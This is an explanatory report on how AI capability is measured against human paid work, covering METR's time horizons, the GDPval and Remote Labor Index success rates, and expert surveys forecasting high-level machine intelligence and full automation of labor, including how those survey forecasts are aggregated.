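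The selection of work probably matters more. Mertens and colleagues left out tasks that an LLM couldn't help with, and wrote examples that needed only a written answer. Counting all the tasks that GPT-4 screened out as failures lowers the overall success rate from 60% to about 38%. Even that is too high, because many of the remaining tasks are only partly text. The success rate was highest, at 69%, in installation, maintenance and repair occupations, where a model can write a good repair plan but can't carry it out. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately included design, audio and video, which earlier tests had neglected.

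Their evaluators could also find faults that are hard to detect in a short text. A client can tell that a corrupted file is useless as soon as they open it, but a reader can't test 700 words of advice just by reading them.

None of the three success rates estimates the share of all paid work that AI can do. GDPval and the MIT study mostly measure how often AI can produce a useful piece of work when somebody has already defined the task. The Remote Labor Index is closer to a test of replacing a worker, but it leaves out work that involves talking to clients or belonging to a team, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could do every remote job.

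### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering and research, such as finding a subtle bug, and have fairly clear right answers. The method has four steps:

1. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks.
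3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the system's chance of success falls as the human time rises.
4. The point at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system may need only minutes.

The curve has the form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log<sub>10</sub>T

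Here p is the chance of success and T is the human time. METR estimates α and β from the results. β is negative, and a more negative β means that success falls more steeply with task length. The left side is zero when the chance of success is 50% and about 1.39 when it is 80%, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 10<sup>1.39/|β|</sup>.

Mertens and colleagues fitted this curve to METR's data and got a β of −1.08, which makes the factor about 19. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. METR fits a separate curve for each system, and a steeper curve makes the gap smaller. Both horizons come from the same results, but which one is relevant depends on how the system is used. An employer who can check the work and discard failures may accept a 50% success rate, but one who wants to leave the system alone will need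 80% or much more.

The gap is far larger on office tasks. Mertens and colleagues found a β of only −0.27 in their own data, which means the two horizons differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The best models in their study succeeded on 60% of tasks that were an hour and a half long, but reached 80% only on tasks of up to about five minutes.

Mertens and colleagues considered several reasons for the difference in slope. METR includes tasks that take only seconds, but removing the shortest ones changed its slope only slightly, to −0.99. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, but their estimates would have to be wrong by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is a likelier explanation. One mistake can make a long program fail, whereas a long report with a weak paragraph may still be acceptable.

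A flat curve also makes the time horizon exaggerate progress. With a β of −0.27, raising the success rate from 60% to 70% multiplies the length of task that a model can do at a fixed success rate by more than 40. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates. A time horizon is most informative when success falls steeply with task length, as it does for software.

By 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best systems. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes. In May it estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but cautioned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also said its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

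Estimates become unreliable at this point because METR has few tasks that long. If there were only five, one extra success would raise the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. If a system completes most of the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50% beyond the data, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Modelling choices matter even for shorter horizons, and a correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR could add longer tasks, but people would have to do them first, and a 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks.

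### Objections to using paid work

Wages depend on how scarce a skill is, as well as on how useful or difficult the work is. Under any definition that weights work by its price, machines' work appears less "economically valuable" as the machines get better and cheaper, because automation changes the price. Suppose the adjuster's software does the nine routine tasks for $1,800 a year instead of $18,000. The total cost of the work falls to $33,800, and the software's share falls from 36% to about 5%.

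The solution is to use prices from before automation. Mazeika and colleagues do this by valuing each project at what the freelancer charged. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which year's prices to use, so someone using pre-automation prices could reasonably claim that machines had met its definition, while someone using current prices denied it.

Jobs also change once machines take over part of them. Mertens and colleagues expect employers to reorganise many jobs so that AI does the tasks it is good at and people do the rest. If the insurer's remaining adjusters spend all their time negotiating, the software's score on the adjuster's job falls from 90% of tasks to zero, although its abilities haven't changed. A list of tasks from a fixed date avoids this but gradually stops describing the work people do.

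Mazeika and colleagues reply to this objection that electronic calculators replaced human calculators but couldn't do the jobs those people took next, because a calculator has no general cognitive skills. An AI that could do all of today's remote work, without having been trained narrowly for it, probably would have such skills and could learn new jobs as they appeared. This argument is persuasive for a system that can do all of that work, but much weaker for one that can do 60% of it, since new jobs may consist largely of the other 40%.

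A third objection is that these definitions leave out unpaid work. They count the work of a home health aide who looks after an old man, but not the same work done by his daughter. The omission matters little for measuring ability, because many unpaid tasks have a paid equivalent, and Nilsson's sample includes cleaners and aides. It matters more for measuring the share of human activity that machines can do, since much of the cooking, cleaning and childcare people do never appears in wage statistics.

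Brynjolfsson has a different worry, that aiming for this kind of AI could lead to a "Turing Trap", in which wealth and power become concentrated and people without power have no way to improve their position. That may be a good reason not to want machines to pass the employment test, but it doesn't make the test a worse measure of what they can do.

### The desk-work system as an employee

About nine of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample consist mainly of desk work, including paralegal, proofreader and financial examiner. If the desk-work system can do all nine acceptably and none of the others, it scores 41% on the employment test. But the system does 5% of desk tasks worse than the median worker. If its work on those tasks is also unacceptable, and they are spread evenly across jobs, any job with 20 or more tasks probably includes one that the system can't do acceptably. Its score could then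 be close to zero.

Whether the system meets OpenAI's definition depends on how much of the economy's value comes from desk work and on whether the system can work without supervision. It would probably score below 95% on GDPval, because experts with 14 years' experience are harder to match than the median worker. These measures all test ability, so it doesn't matter that few firms use the system.

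## High-level machine intelligence in surveys of researchers

Most of the dates people quote for human-level AI come from surveys of researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) identifies 19 surveys on the subject, the earliest from 1972. Each survey had to define "human level" in a sentence or two for busy respondents, and the definitions differ in which people the machine has to match, how many tasks it has to do, and whether it has to be cheap.

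### From "adult human level" to "most human professions"

A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". The AI researcher Donald Michie described the survey the following year. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reproduce the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*: nobody chose 5 years, 1% chose 10, 17% chose 20, 19% chose 50 and 25% chose more than 50.

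These figures add up to only 62%, and Michie's account is too brief to explain the rest. If the other 38% gave no answer, then about 60% of those who did answer expected human-level machines by 2022. If the other 38% thought such machines would never arrive, only 37% of the whole group expected them by then. The poll therefore can't be used to find the date by which half the scientists expected human-level machines. It also left each scientist to decide what "adult human level" meant.

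A poll at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held 50 years after the meeting that founded the field, used a more explicit but much more demanding standard. The question was when machines would be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said never and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

Müller and Bostrom wanted a question that more experts would be willing to answer. They thought "human-level intelligence" was elusive and would put people off, and that terms like "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" would associate the survey with particular groups. They therefore invented the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as a machine able to practise "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

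This wording still left room for disagreement. One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant, and whether they were counting professions or the people who work in them. If ten of a country's 100 professions employ 60% of its workers, a machine that can do only those ten qualifies when workers are counted, but not when professions are.

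Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, asking for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
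| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall date of 2040 largely reflects the replies of attendees at the AGI conferences, who were committed to pursuing general AI and made up 42% of respondents. The other three groups gave dates eight to ten years later. Only 4% of respondents said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, far fewer than the 41% who had said "never" at Dartmouth. The two surveys polled different people and asked different questions. The Dartmouth question was about simulating every aspect of a mind, and a machine can do most professions without that ability.

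### Every task, or nine in ten

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) kept the name HLMI but used a much stricter definition: HLMI exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The paper's 2016 survey was the first round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts repeated in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

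The later definition of HLMI replaced Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" with "every task", and "at least as well" with "better". It also required machines to be cheaper than people and to work without help. Under this definition, a single task that is hard to automate, such as tuning pianos, would be enough to delay HLMI.

Two further instructions make the definition less demanding. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the 2022 and 2023 rounds told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes only from being human, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The definition doesn't specify which human workers the machines must beat, although "every task better" suggests the best ones.

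In 2019, Zhang and colleagues loosened the definition again and took the H in HLMI to mean "human-level". Their version requires machines to be "collectively able" to do more than 90% of all economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task". It clarifies several points that earlier wordings left open by giving a percentage, comparing the machine with an ordinary professional, and using the word "collectively" to let many specialised systems count together. It has no cost condition and doesn't require the machines to work unaided.

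A year earlier, *High-level machine intelligence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, had put a similar question to 2,000 members of the US public. It asked when machines would be better than "the median human (today)" at almost all the tasks that matter in today's economy. The question left out the words "paid to do that task", which makes the standard much lower for skilled work such as surgery if respondents take the wording literally.

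| Survey | Year asked | Sample | Reference human | Share of tasks | Cost condition | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | An adult | Not specified | None | Unclear |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people from four expert groups | A typical human | Most professions | None | 2040 |
| ESPAI | 2016 | 352 machine learning authors | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than workers | 2061 |
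| GovAI | 2018 | 2,000 members of the US public | The median human | Almost all economically relevant tasks | None | 2026 |
| Zhang and colleagues, main sample | 2019 | 289 machine learning authors | The median person paid to do the task | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | None | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2016 wording | 2019 | 49 people from the 2016 survey | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than workers | 2076 |
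| ESPAI | 2022 | 738 machine learning authors | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than workers | 2060 |
| ESPAI | 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than workers | 2047 |
| ESPAI | 2024 | 1,580 AI authors | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than workers | 2042 |

### The desk-work system under each wording

The desk-work system isn't HLMI as Grace et al. define it, because it fails on 5% of desk tasks and on all manual ones.

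The machine also fails the 2019 wording, which requires it to do over 90% of all economically relevant tasks. It could pass only in an economy with very little manual work, where about 95% of those tasks were desk tasks. It also fails the version put to the US public, which requires "almost all" tasks, because it can't do manual work such as laying bricks or changing bandages. Lowering the standard of comparison wouldn't change that result.

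Müller and Bostrom's wording is the hardest to apply. The system only has to match a typical human, who has never done most of these jobs, rather than a typical accountant or paralegal, so its weak spots may not count against it. The system might therefore be able to carry out every desk profession, but fewer than half of the jobs in Nilsson's sample (nine of 22) consist mainly of desk work. If workers are counted instead of professions, the system could qualify in a country where most people work at desks.

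Michie's wording gives no rule to apply, and none of the five requires adoption.

### Do looser definitions bring earlier dates?

In their first paper, Grace and colleagues noted that earlier surveys often used less demanding definitions and so, all else being equal, should produce earlier dates. Later surveys can be used to check this, although the surveys usually differed in other ways too.

Respondents' date for HLMI was 2040 under Müller and Bostrom's looser definition and 2061 under the 2016 definition, a gap of 21 years in the predicted direction. However, the two surveys asked the question in different formats. Müller and Bostrom asked everyone for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability. The 2016 survey asked only some respondents that, and asked the rest for the probability that HLMI would exist by a given year. The formats are logically equivalent, but people answer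 them differently. In the 2023 round, by Grace and colleagues, respondents who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who named probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. The combined figure was 24 years.

If the format had the same effect in 2016, asking all respondents to name years would have cut the forecast from 45 years to about 32, or 2048. That date lies between the 2040 forecast of Müller and Bostrom's whole sample and the 2050 forecast of the most-cited authors in it. The correction is rough, and the two teams also combined individual answers in different ways. Still, much of the 21-year gap seems to have come from the format and the choice of respondents, and the definition may explain little of it.

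The 2019 survey allows a better comparison because it used both formats and drew on authors from the same two conferences as the 2016 and 2022 rounds, NeurIPS and ICML. Forecasts under the strict definition were 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, so they would probably have been about the same in 2019. Zhang and colleagues' looser definition gave 2060. When they reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own method, the strict definition gave 2058, two years earlier than the looser one. Dropping a tenth of the tasks, the cost condition and the requirement to work unaided seems to have made no difference to the forecasts.

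A smaller sample from Zhang and colleagues gives the opposite result. They also put the strict 2016 wording to people who had answered it three years before, and the 49 usable replies gave a date of 2076. That is 16 years later than the date from the looser wording in the same survey, as predicted. But these 49 people had given a slightly late date the first time, 2062. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia, who tend to expect HLMI sooner, were also less likely to reply again. The group's forecast moved 14 years later between the surveys even though the wording was the same, and that change was not statistically significant. A sample that small can't distinguish a 16-year effect of the definition from chance, so the comparison between samples of hundreds deserves more weight.

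People distinguish between definitions when they see several at once. At a 2009 conference on AGI, 21 attendees estimated a 50% chance that AI would pass the school exams of a nine-year-old by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The same people answered all three questions, so the differences can't come from the sample. The dates roughly follow the order of difficulty.

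Researchers who see only one definition may read it less closely than those who see more than one. They may give the date they already had in mind for human-level AI in general, whether the text says 90% of tasks or all of them. Or they may read it carefully and expect machines to master the last tenth of tasks soon after the rest. Assigning the two wordings at random within one survey would show whether the definition matters, and asking respondents how long the last tenth would take would help to separate the two explanations. Wording can change the dates researchers give, since ESPAI respondents put the automation of every occupation decades later than HLMI, though the two sound almost alike.

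Since 2022, the year of the survey has affected forecasts of HLMI more than the definition has. ESPAI's date for HLMI moved 18 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and December 2024, although its wording did not change. Its strict definition, which requires machines to do every task, therefore got nearly the same date in 2024 (2042) as Müller and Bostrom's looser one, which requires them to do most professions, had about twelve years earlier. The definition still makes a difference, but comparing only these two surveys would hide it.

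### Why the public expected HLMI so soon

The US public gave by far the earliest date for HLMI. In 2018, the median respondent put the chance of HLMI by 2028 at 54%. When GovAI combined the answers using the 2016 researcher survey's method, the chance reached 50% in 2026. In 2019, researchers gave 2060 as the 50% date for a definition that covered nearly the same share of tasks.

GovAI doubts that the definition explains the gap between the public and the experts, because the gap seems too large and because a 2017 pilot survey got similar answers from the public with what GovAI describes as the 2016 researchers' definition. But the pilot wording it quotes refers to computers "that can operate with the intelligence of an average human being". That is much looser than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the pilot doesn't show how the public would have answered the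 stricter question.

Better evidence comes from a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked both AI experts and readers of a news article about AI. The median expert gave 2061 and the median reader 2039. This 22-year difference arose within one survey, so most of the 34-year gap between the public and the researchers could come from who answered. The question format doesn't explain the gap, because GovAI asked everyone for probabilities by given years, which leads researchers to give later dates.

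### Who answers the surveys

The ESPAI surveys go to everyone who recently published at certain venues and whose email address AI Impacts can find. The 2016 survey used two machine learning conferences. Since 2023 the surveys have used six venues that cover more of AI, and researchers from the four new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two. Selecting people by publication venue is more transparent than choosing experts by reputation. It also depends less on the organisers' contacts than Müller and Bostrom's survey did, where half of the groups surveyed had attended conferences organised by Müller, Bostrom or both.

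Most people invited to the surveys don't reply. The response rate was 21% in 2016 and 15% in 2023. The 2024 round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), had 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, or 10%. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who reply resemble those who don't. The 2016 team looked up public information on about 400 people in each group and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. Zhang and colleagues, whose survey had a 20% response rate, found that respondents were somewhat less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work at universities, but did not consider the bias worrying.

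AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports larger differences for 2023. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as invited researchers in general, though they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely to take part. This second difference probably makes the published date too late, because in 2016 Asian-educated respondents expected HLMI in 30 years and North American-educated ones in 74.

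The effect is probably modest. Suppose 40% of the people invited had studied in Asia and the rest in North America, and the two groups expected HLMI in 30 and 74 years. The average for everyone invited would be about 56 years. At the lower response rate, Asian-educated researchers would make up only 34% of respondents, and the survey average would be about 59 years.

None of these checks covers people who were never invited. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the 2024 round probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Including more of them would probably make the forecast date earlier. Portfolio also cites a separate panel whose median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, although those companies' staff may not share their chief executives' optimism.

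### Criticisms and replies

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't rule this out, because both groups chose to work on AI. Müller and Bostrom's survey offers a little evidence against it. Attendees of their philosophy conference, who were often sceptical of claims about easy progress, gave 2048 as the year by which HLMI was 50% likely, slightly earlier than the most-cited technical authors did. The evidence is weak because the comparison includes only 43 philosophers and theorists and 29 technical authors.

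Other critics argue that the response rate is too low, or that people worried about AI are more likely to take part. AI Impacts replies that a response rate of around 10% is to be expected for surveys sent to over 20,000 people, and that a comparable recent survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. It paid respondents, and its invitation to the 2023 survey described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their views about danger. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so people dropping out could have caused little bias.

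AI Impacts accepts that researchers who work on AI safety are probably more likely to respond. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little about the subject gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, the same as everyone else.

That is a good defense of the survey's figures on risk, which attract most of the criticism, but it doesn't directly concern the date of HLMI. People with a special interest in the topic may well expect HLMI sooner. In 2012, attendees of the AGI conferences gave a date ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did. If a tenth of ESPAI respondents also expected HLMI ten years sooner than the rest, they would bring the average forward by only about a year, so this bias is unlikely to matter much.

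The answers also conflict. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, described the 2023 round as "full of contradictions". AI Impacts asks about the same topic in several ways, partly to find out how much the wording matters, and reports the differences, but readers can't tell from these which answer to believe. When two equivalent formats give 17 and 34 years, the published figure of 24 is a compromise between them.

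A more basic objection is that AI researchers have no technical basis for predicting events decades away. AI Impacts largely concedes this and recommends treating the dates as rough estimates. It adds that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than policymakers' unstated ones. This is a reasonable argument for running the surveys, but it doesn't justify relying on a difference of five years between forecasts, such as 2042 and 2047.

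### A looser definition in October 2026

The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026 about AGI rather than HLMI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Under this definition, 22.3% of the researchers said AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it was impossible.

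The definition is looser than ESPAI's in almost every respect. It covers a wide range of tasks instead of all of them, leaves out physical work, requires the machine only to equal a person, and sets no limit on cost. Someone can therefore think that current models meet it and still deny that HLMI exists, because no machine can yet do all the tasks of plumbers and nurses better and more cheaply than people can. The desk-work system would meet most of the definition, but it would be uncertain how well it handles tasks unlike those it was trained on.

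Together, the answers give a median date for AGI between about 2029 and 2031, more than ten years before ESPAI's date for HLMI. The definition can't explain the whole gap, because Cybernews asked its question almost two years later, after rapid progress in AI, and its respondents included researchers who had posted preprints, not only those who had published at leading venues.

In the same poll, Cybernews asked about artificial superintelligence, a system far better than the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. Only 5.9% of the researchers said it exists, compared with 22.3% for AGI. Both questions went to the same sample in the same year, so the difference must come from what the researchers were asked about. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* interprets the claims that AGI already exists as a sign of continuing disagreement over its definition.

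The poll is too small to give a precise figure for the field. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, the share who think that AGI exists could be between about 14% and 30%. The answers are also hard to reconcile, because 52.4% of respondents said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% said that it exists already or will within five years. At least 19 respondents must have given both answers. They may expect the breakthrough very soon, or they may have used a more demanding idea of AGI for one question than for the other.

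## Why tasks and occupations give survey dates decades apart

ESPAI, the survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts has run four times, has two questions about when machines will outperform people at everything. The question about tasks gives the HLMI date, and the one about occupations gives the date for full automation of labor (FAOL). In every round, the FAOL date has been more than half a century after the HLMI date.

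### The two questions

HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues call an occupation fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". They then restate this condition: whatever the occupation, it must be possible to build machines that "carry out the task" at lower cost and to a higher standard than people do. Respondents get the same instructions as for HLMI, including to consider feasibility, not adoption.

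The questions also differ in what comes before them. Only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL question comes at the end of a series. Respondents first estimate when four occupations will become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then think of an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to do so, and estimate its date too.

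| Survey round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 results appeared in September 2026 in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Portfolio reports the two dates.

The FAOL date is much less stable than the HLMI date. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Over the next fourteen months, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. The gap also depends on the probability used. In the 2023 round, the dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

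### Why the gap is a puzzle

Taken literally, the definitions suggest that FAOL should come no later than HLMI:

1. An occupation consists of tasks.
2. Once HLMI exists, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
3. They can therefore do all the tasks in every occupation better and more cheaply.
4. Machines that can do all the tasks in an occupation better and more cheaply can do the occupation better and more cheaply.
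5. FAOL therefore exists by the time HLMI does.

If anything, HLMI should come later, because "every task" could include things that nobody does for a living. One small objection to step 4 is that passing work between machines might add costs that no single task has. That could justify a delay, but hardly one of 69 years. The FAOL question even uses "the task" to mean an occupation, and if "task" has that meaning in HLMI too, then HLMI covers occupations directly. Grace and colleagues conclude a little more cautiously that HLMI either implies FAOL or suggests that it is close.

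Different people answered the HLMI and FAOL questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Someone who saw both questions might have noticed the conflict and adjusted one of the dates. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions on average, and a gap this large has to come from the questions or the material around them. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect.

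Rewording a question doesn't always change these respondents' answers so much. The same survey asked about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four ways, and according to AI Impacts the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

Respondents answer all the questions about dates in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, they say how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last period is 40 years, a mistake in an earlier round that AI Impacts has kept so that the rounds stay comparable.)

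Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from the 2023 round. These are the medians, before any processing:

| Format | Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
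| Fixed years | Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Fixed years | Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

The raw answers show the same effect of question format as the published HLMI figures. The 50% chance fell 20 years ahead for respondents who named years and 40 years ahead for those who named probabilities. One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it eventually will, whereas asking for probabilities lets a doubtful respondent enter 0% for all three dates.

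In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, the longest period offered. The date at which such a respondent would reach 50% is therefore an extrapolation.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL also appears in these medians, so the statistical processing didn't create it. Among people who answered in the same format, the median time until a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Even the longer of the two HLMI medians, 40 years, is 30 years shorter than the FAOL median. The cause must be how respondents understood the questions.

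### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. According to Portfolio, the 2024 report also describes the cause as unclear, but suggests that the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute.

Respondents may have considered adoption when answering the FAOL question, despite being told not to. Unlike "high-level machine intelligence", "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy rather than a machine. thezvi suggests that respondents may expect people to bar AI from at least one job. Since FAOL requires every occupation, barring AI from just one, such as judge, would be enough to delay it.

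The answers about retail salespeople are some evidence against this. Respondents saw the same instruction for that occupation, and shoppers who prefer human staff could delay adoption there too. Yet in the fixed-years format the median respondent gave a 50% chance that the job would be automatable within 20 years and 90% within 50, so respondents don't seem to have added a long delay for adoption for that job. They may still have added one for FAOL, which depends on the most resistant occupation, not a typical one.

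Only the HLMI question includes the assumption of no major disruption, but this difference can't explain much of the gap. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 34.7% within 20 years and FAOL 12.3%. Disruption alone could explain those figures only if respondents believed there was about a 65% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent FAOL in that time.

The questions before FAOL are a more plausible cause. Just before reaching FAOL, respondents name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated, so they have a hard case in mind. People answering the HLMI question should also think of the hardest task, but nothing prompts them to.

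However, a gap appeared before respondents had to name that last occupation. In 2023 their dates for surgeons and AI researchers were later than the other group's date for HLMI, which by definition includes everything people in both jobs do. Searching for a last occupation may widen the gap, but it can't be the only cause.

The dates for these two occupations also help test other explanations. Perhaps people imagine only mental work when they read "task" but physical work too when they read "occupation". That would explain a late date for surgeons but not for AI researchers, who work mostly at computers. Expected resistance to adoption also fits surgeons better, because an AI company would have little reason to turn down a better and cheaper researcher.

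The idea that an occupation is more than its tasks does fit AI researchers. A researcher has to decide which problem is worth a year's work, notice when a result looks wrong, and take responsibility for the conclusions. If a respondent thinks of a task as a well-specified piece of work with a clear end, machines could do every task long before they could do the whole job. A respondent who thinks this way in effect rejects step 1 of the argument. A defender of the argument can reply that choosing a problem is also a task, so "every task" includes it. That is the natural reading of the definition, but respondents may not have read it that way.

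Progress also looks slower when one counts occupations. The desk-work system can do nearly all the tasks in desk jobs, but if its failures are spread evenly, most of those occupations still include a task it can't do. Someone who extrapolates from progress so far would give a later date for occupations, even though a system that can do every task can also do every occupation.

Finally, respondents may not take "every task" literally, and may instead give the date they have in mind for human-level AI in general. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests this, since asking about 90% of tasks instead of all of them made no clear difference to the date.

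Another result from 2023 fits the same explanation. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then extrapolated that rate. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 years they gave for FAOL. The HLMI date looks much like a forecast of when a typical area of AI research will succeed, which is a far lower standard than machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

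The last two explanations have the most evidence, and both concern the word "task", but they lead to different conclusions. If respondents think an occupation is more than its tasks, the two dates are forecasts of different events, and both can be reasonable. If respondents read "every" loosely, the HLMI date is too early for the survey's definition of HLMI. To help distinguish these explanations, AI Impacts could ask some respondents, before the HLMI question, to name the last task that machines will master. If those respondents gave HLMI dates decades later than the others did, it would suggest that people normally answer without thinking about the hardest tasks.

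### From three answers to one curve

The published dates don't come directly from the medians above. Grace and colleagues turn the answers into a single aggregate forecast in four steps:

1. Each respondent supplies three points, each pairing a year with a probability.
2. The researchers fit a gamma distribution to the three points. This is a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The chance of the milestone happening at time t is proportional to t<sup>k−1</sup>e<sup>−t/θ</sup>, and adding this up from the survey date gives F(t), the chance that it has happened by then. The researchers choose k and θ to make the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible.
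3. For each year, they take the mean of all the respondents' curves: (F<sub>1</sub>(t) + F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + F<sub>n</sub>(t)) / n.
4. The 50% date is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%.

Suppose three respondents, Ana, Ben and Chloe, expect a 50% chance of reaching a milestone within 10, 40 and 200 years respectively. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose their other answers fit a gamma curve with a shape parameter of 1. The chance that the milestone hasn't happened then halves every 10 years for Ana, every 40 for Ben and every 200 for Chloe. Ana, for example, would have given 1.5 years for a 10% chance and 33 years for a 90% chance.

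| Years after the survey | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 16% | 3% | 23% | 16% |
| 20 | 75% | 29% | 7% | 37% | 29% |
| 40 | 94% | 50% | 13% | 52% | 50% |
| 80 | 100% | 75% | 24% | 66% | 75% |
| 200 | 100% | 97% | 50% | 82% | 97% |

The mean reaches 50% after about 36 years, and the median, which here is always Ben's curve, reaches it after 40. They differ more at either end. The mean reaches 20% after 8 years, because Ana's curve raises it, while the median takes 13. The mean reaches 80% only after about 173 years, because Chloe's curve lowers it, while the median takes 93.

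Now suppose Chloe instead says the milestone will never happen. The median doesn't change, but the mean takes 45 years to reach 50% and can never rise above 67%, since a third of the respondents give the milestone no chance.

Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data for every milestone he plotted. The median starts below the mean and eventually overtakes it. Respondents split more sharply over FAOL than they do over HLMI at any date. One large cluster puts the chance of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 near zero, and another puts it near 100%, so the 50% date falls between the two groups.

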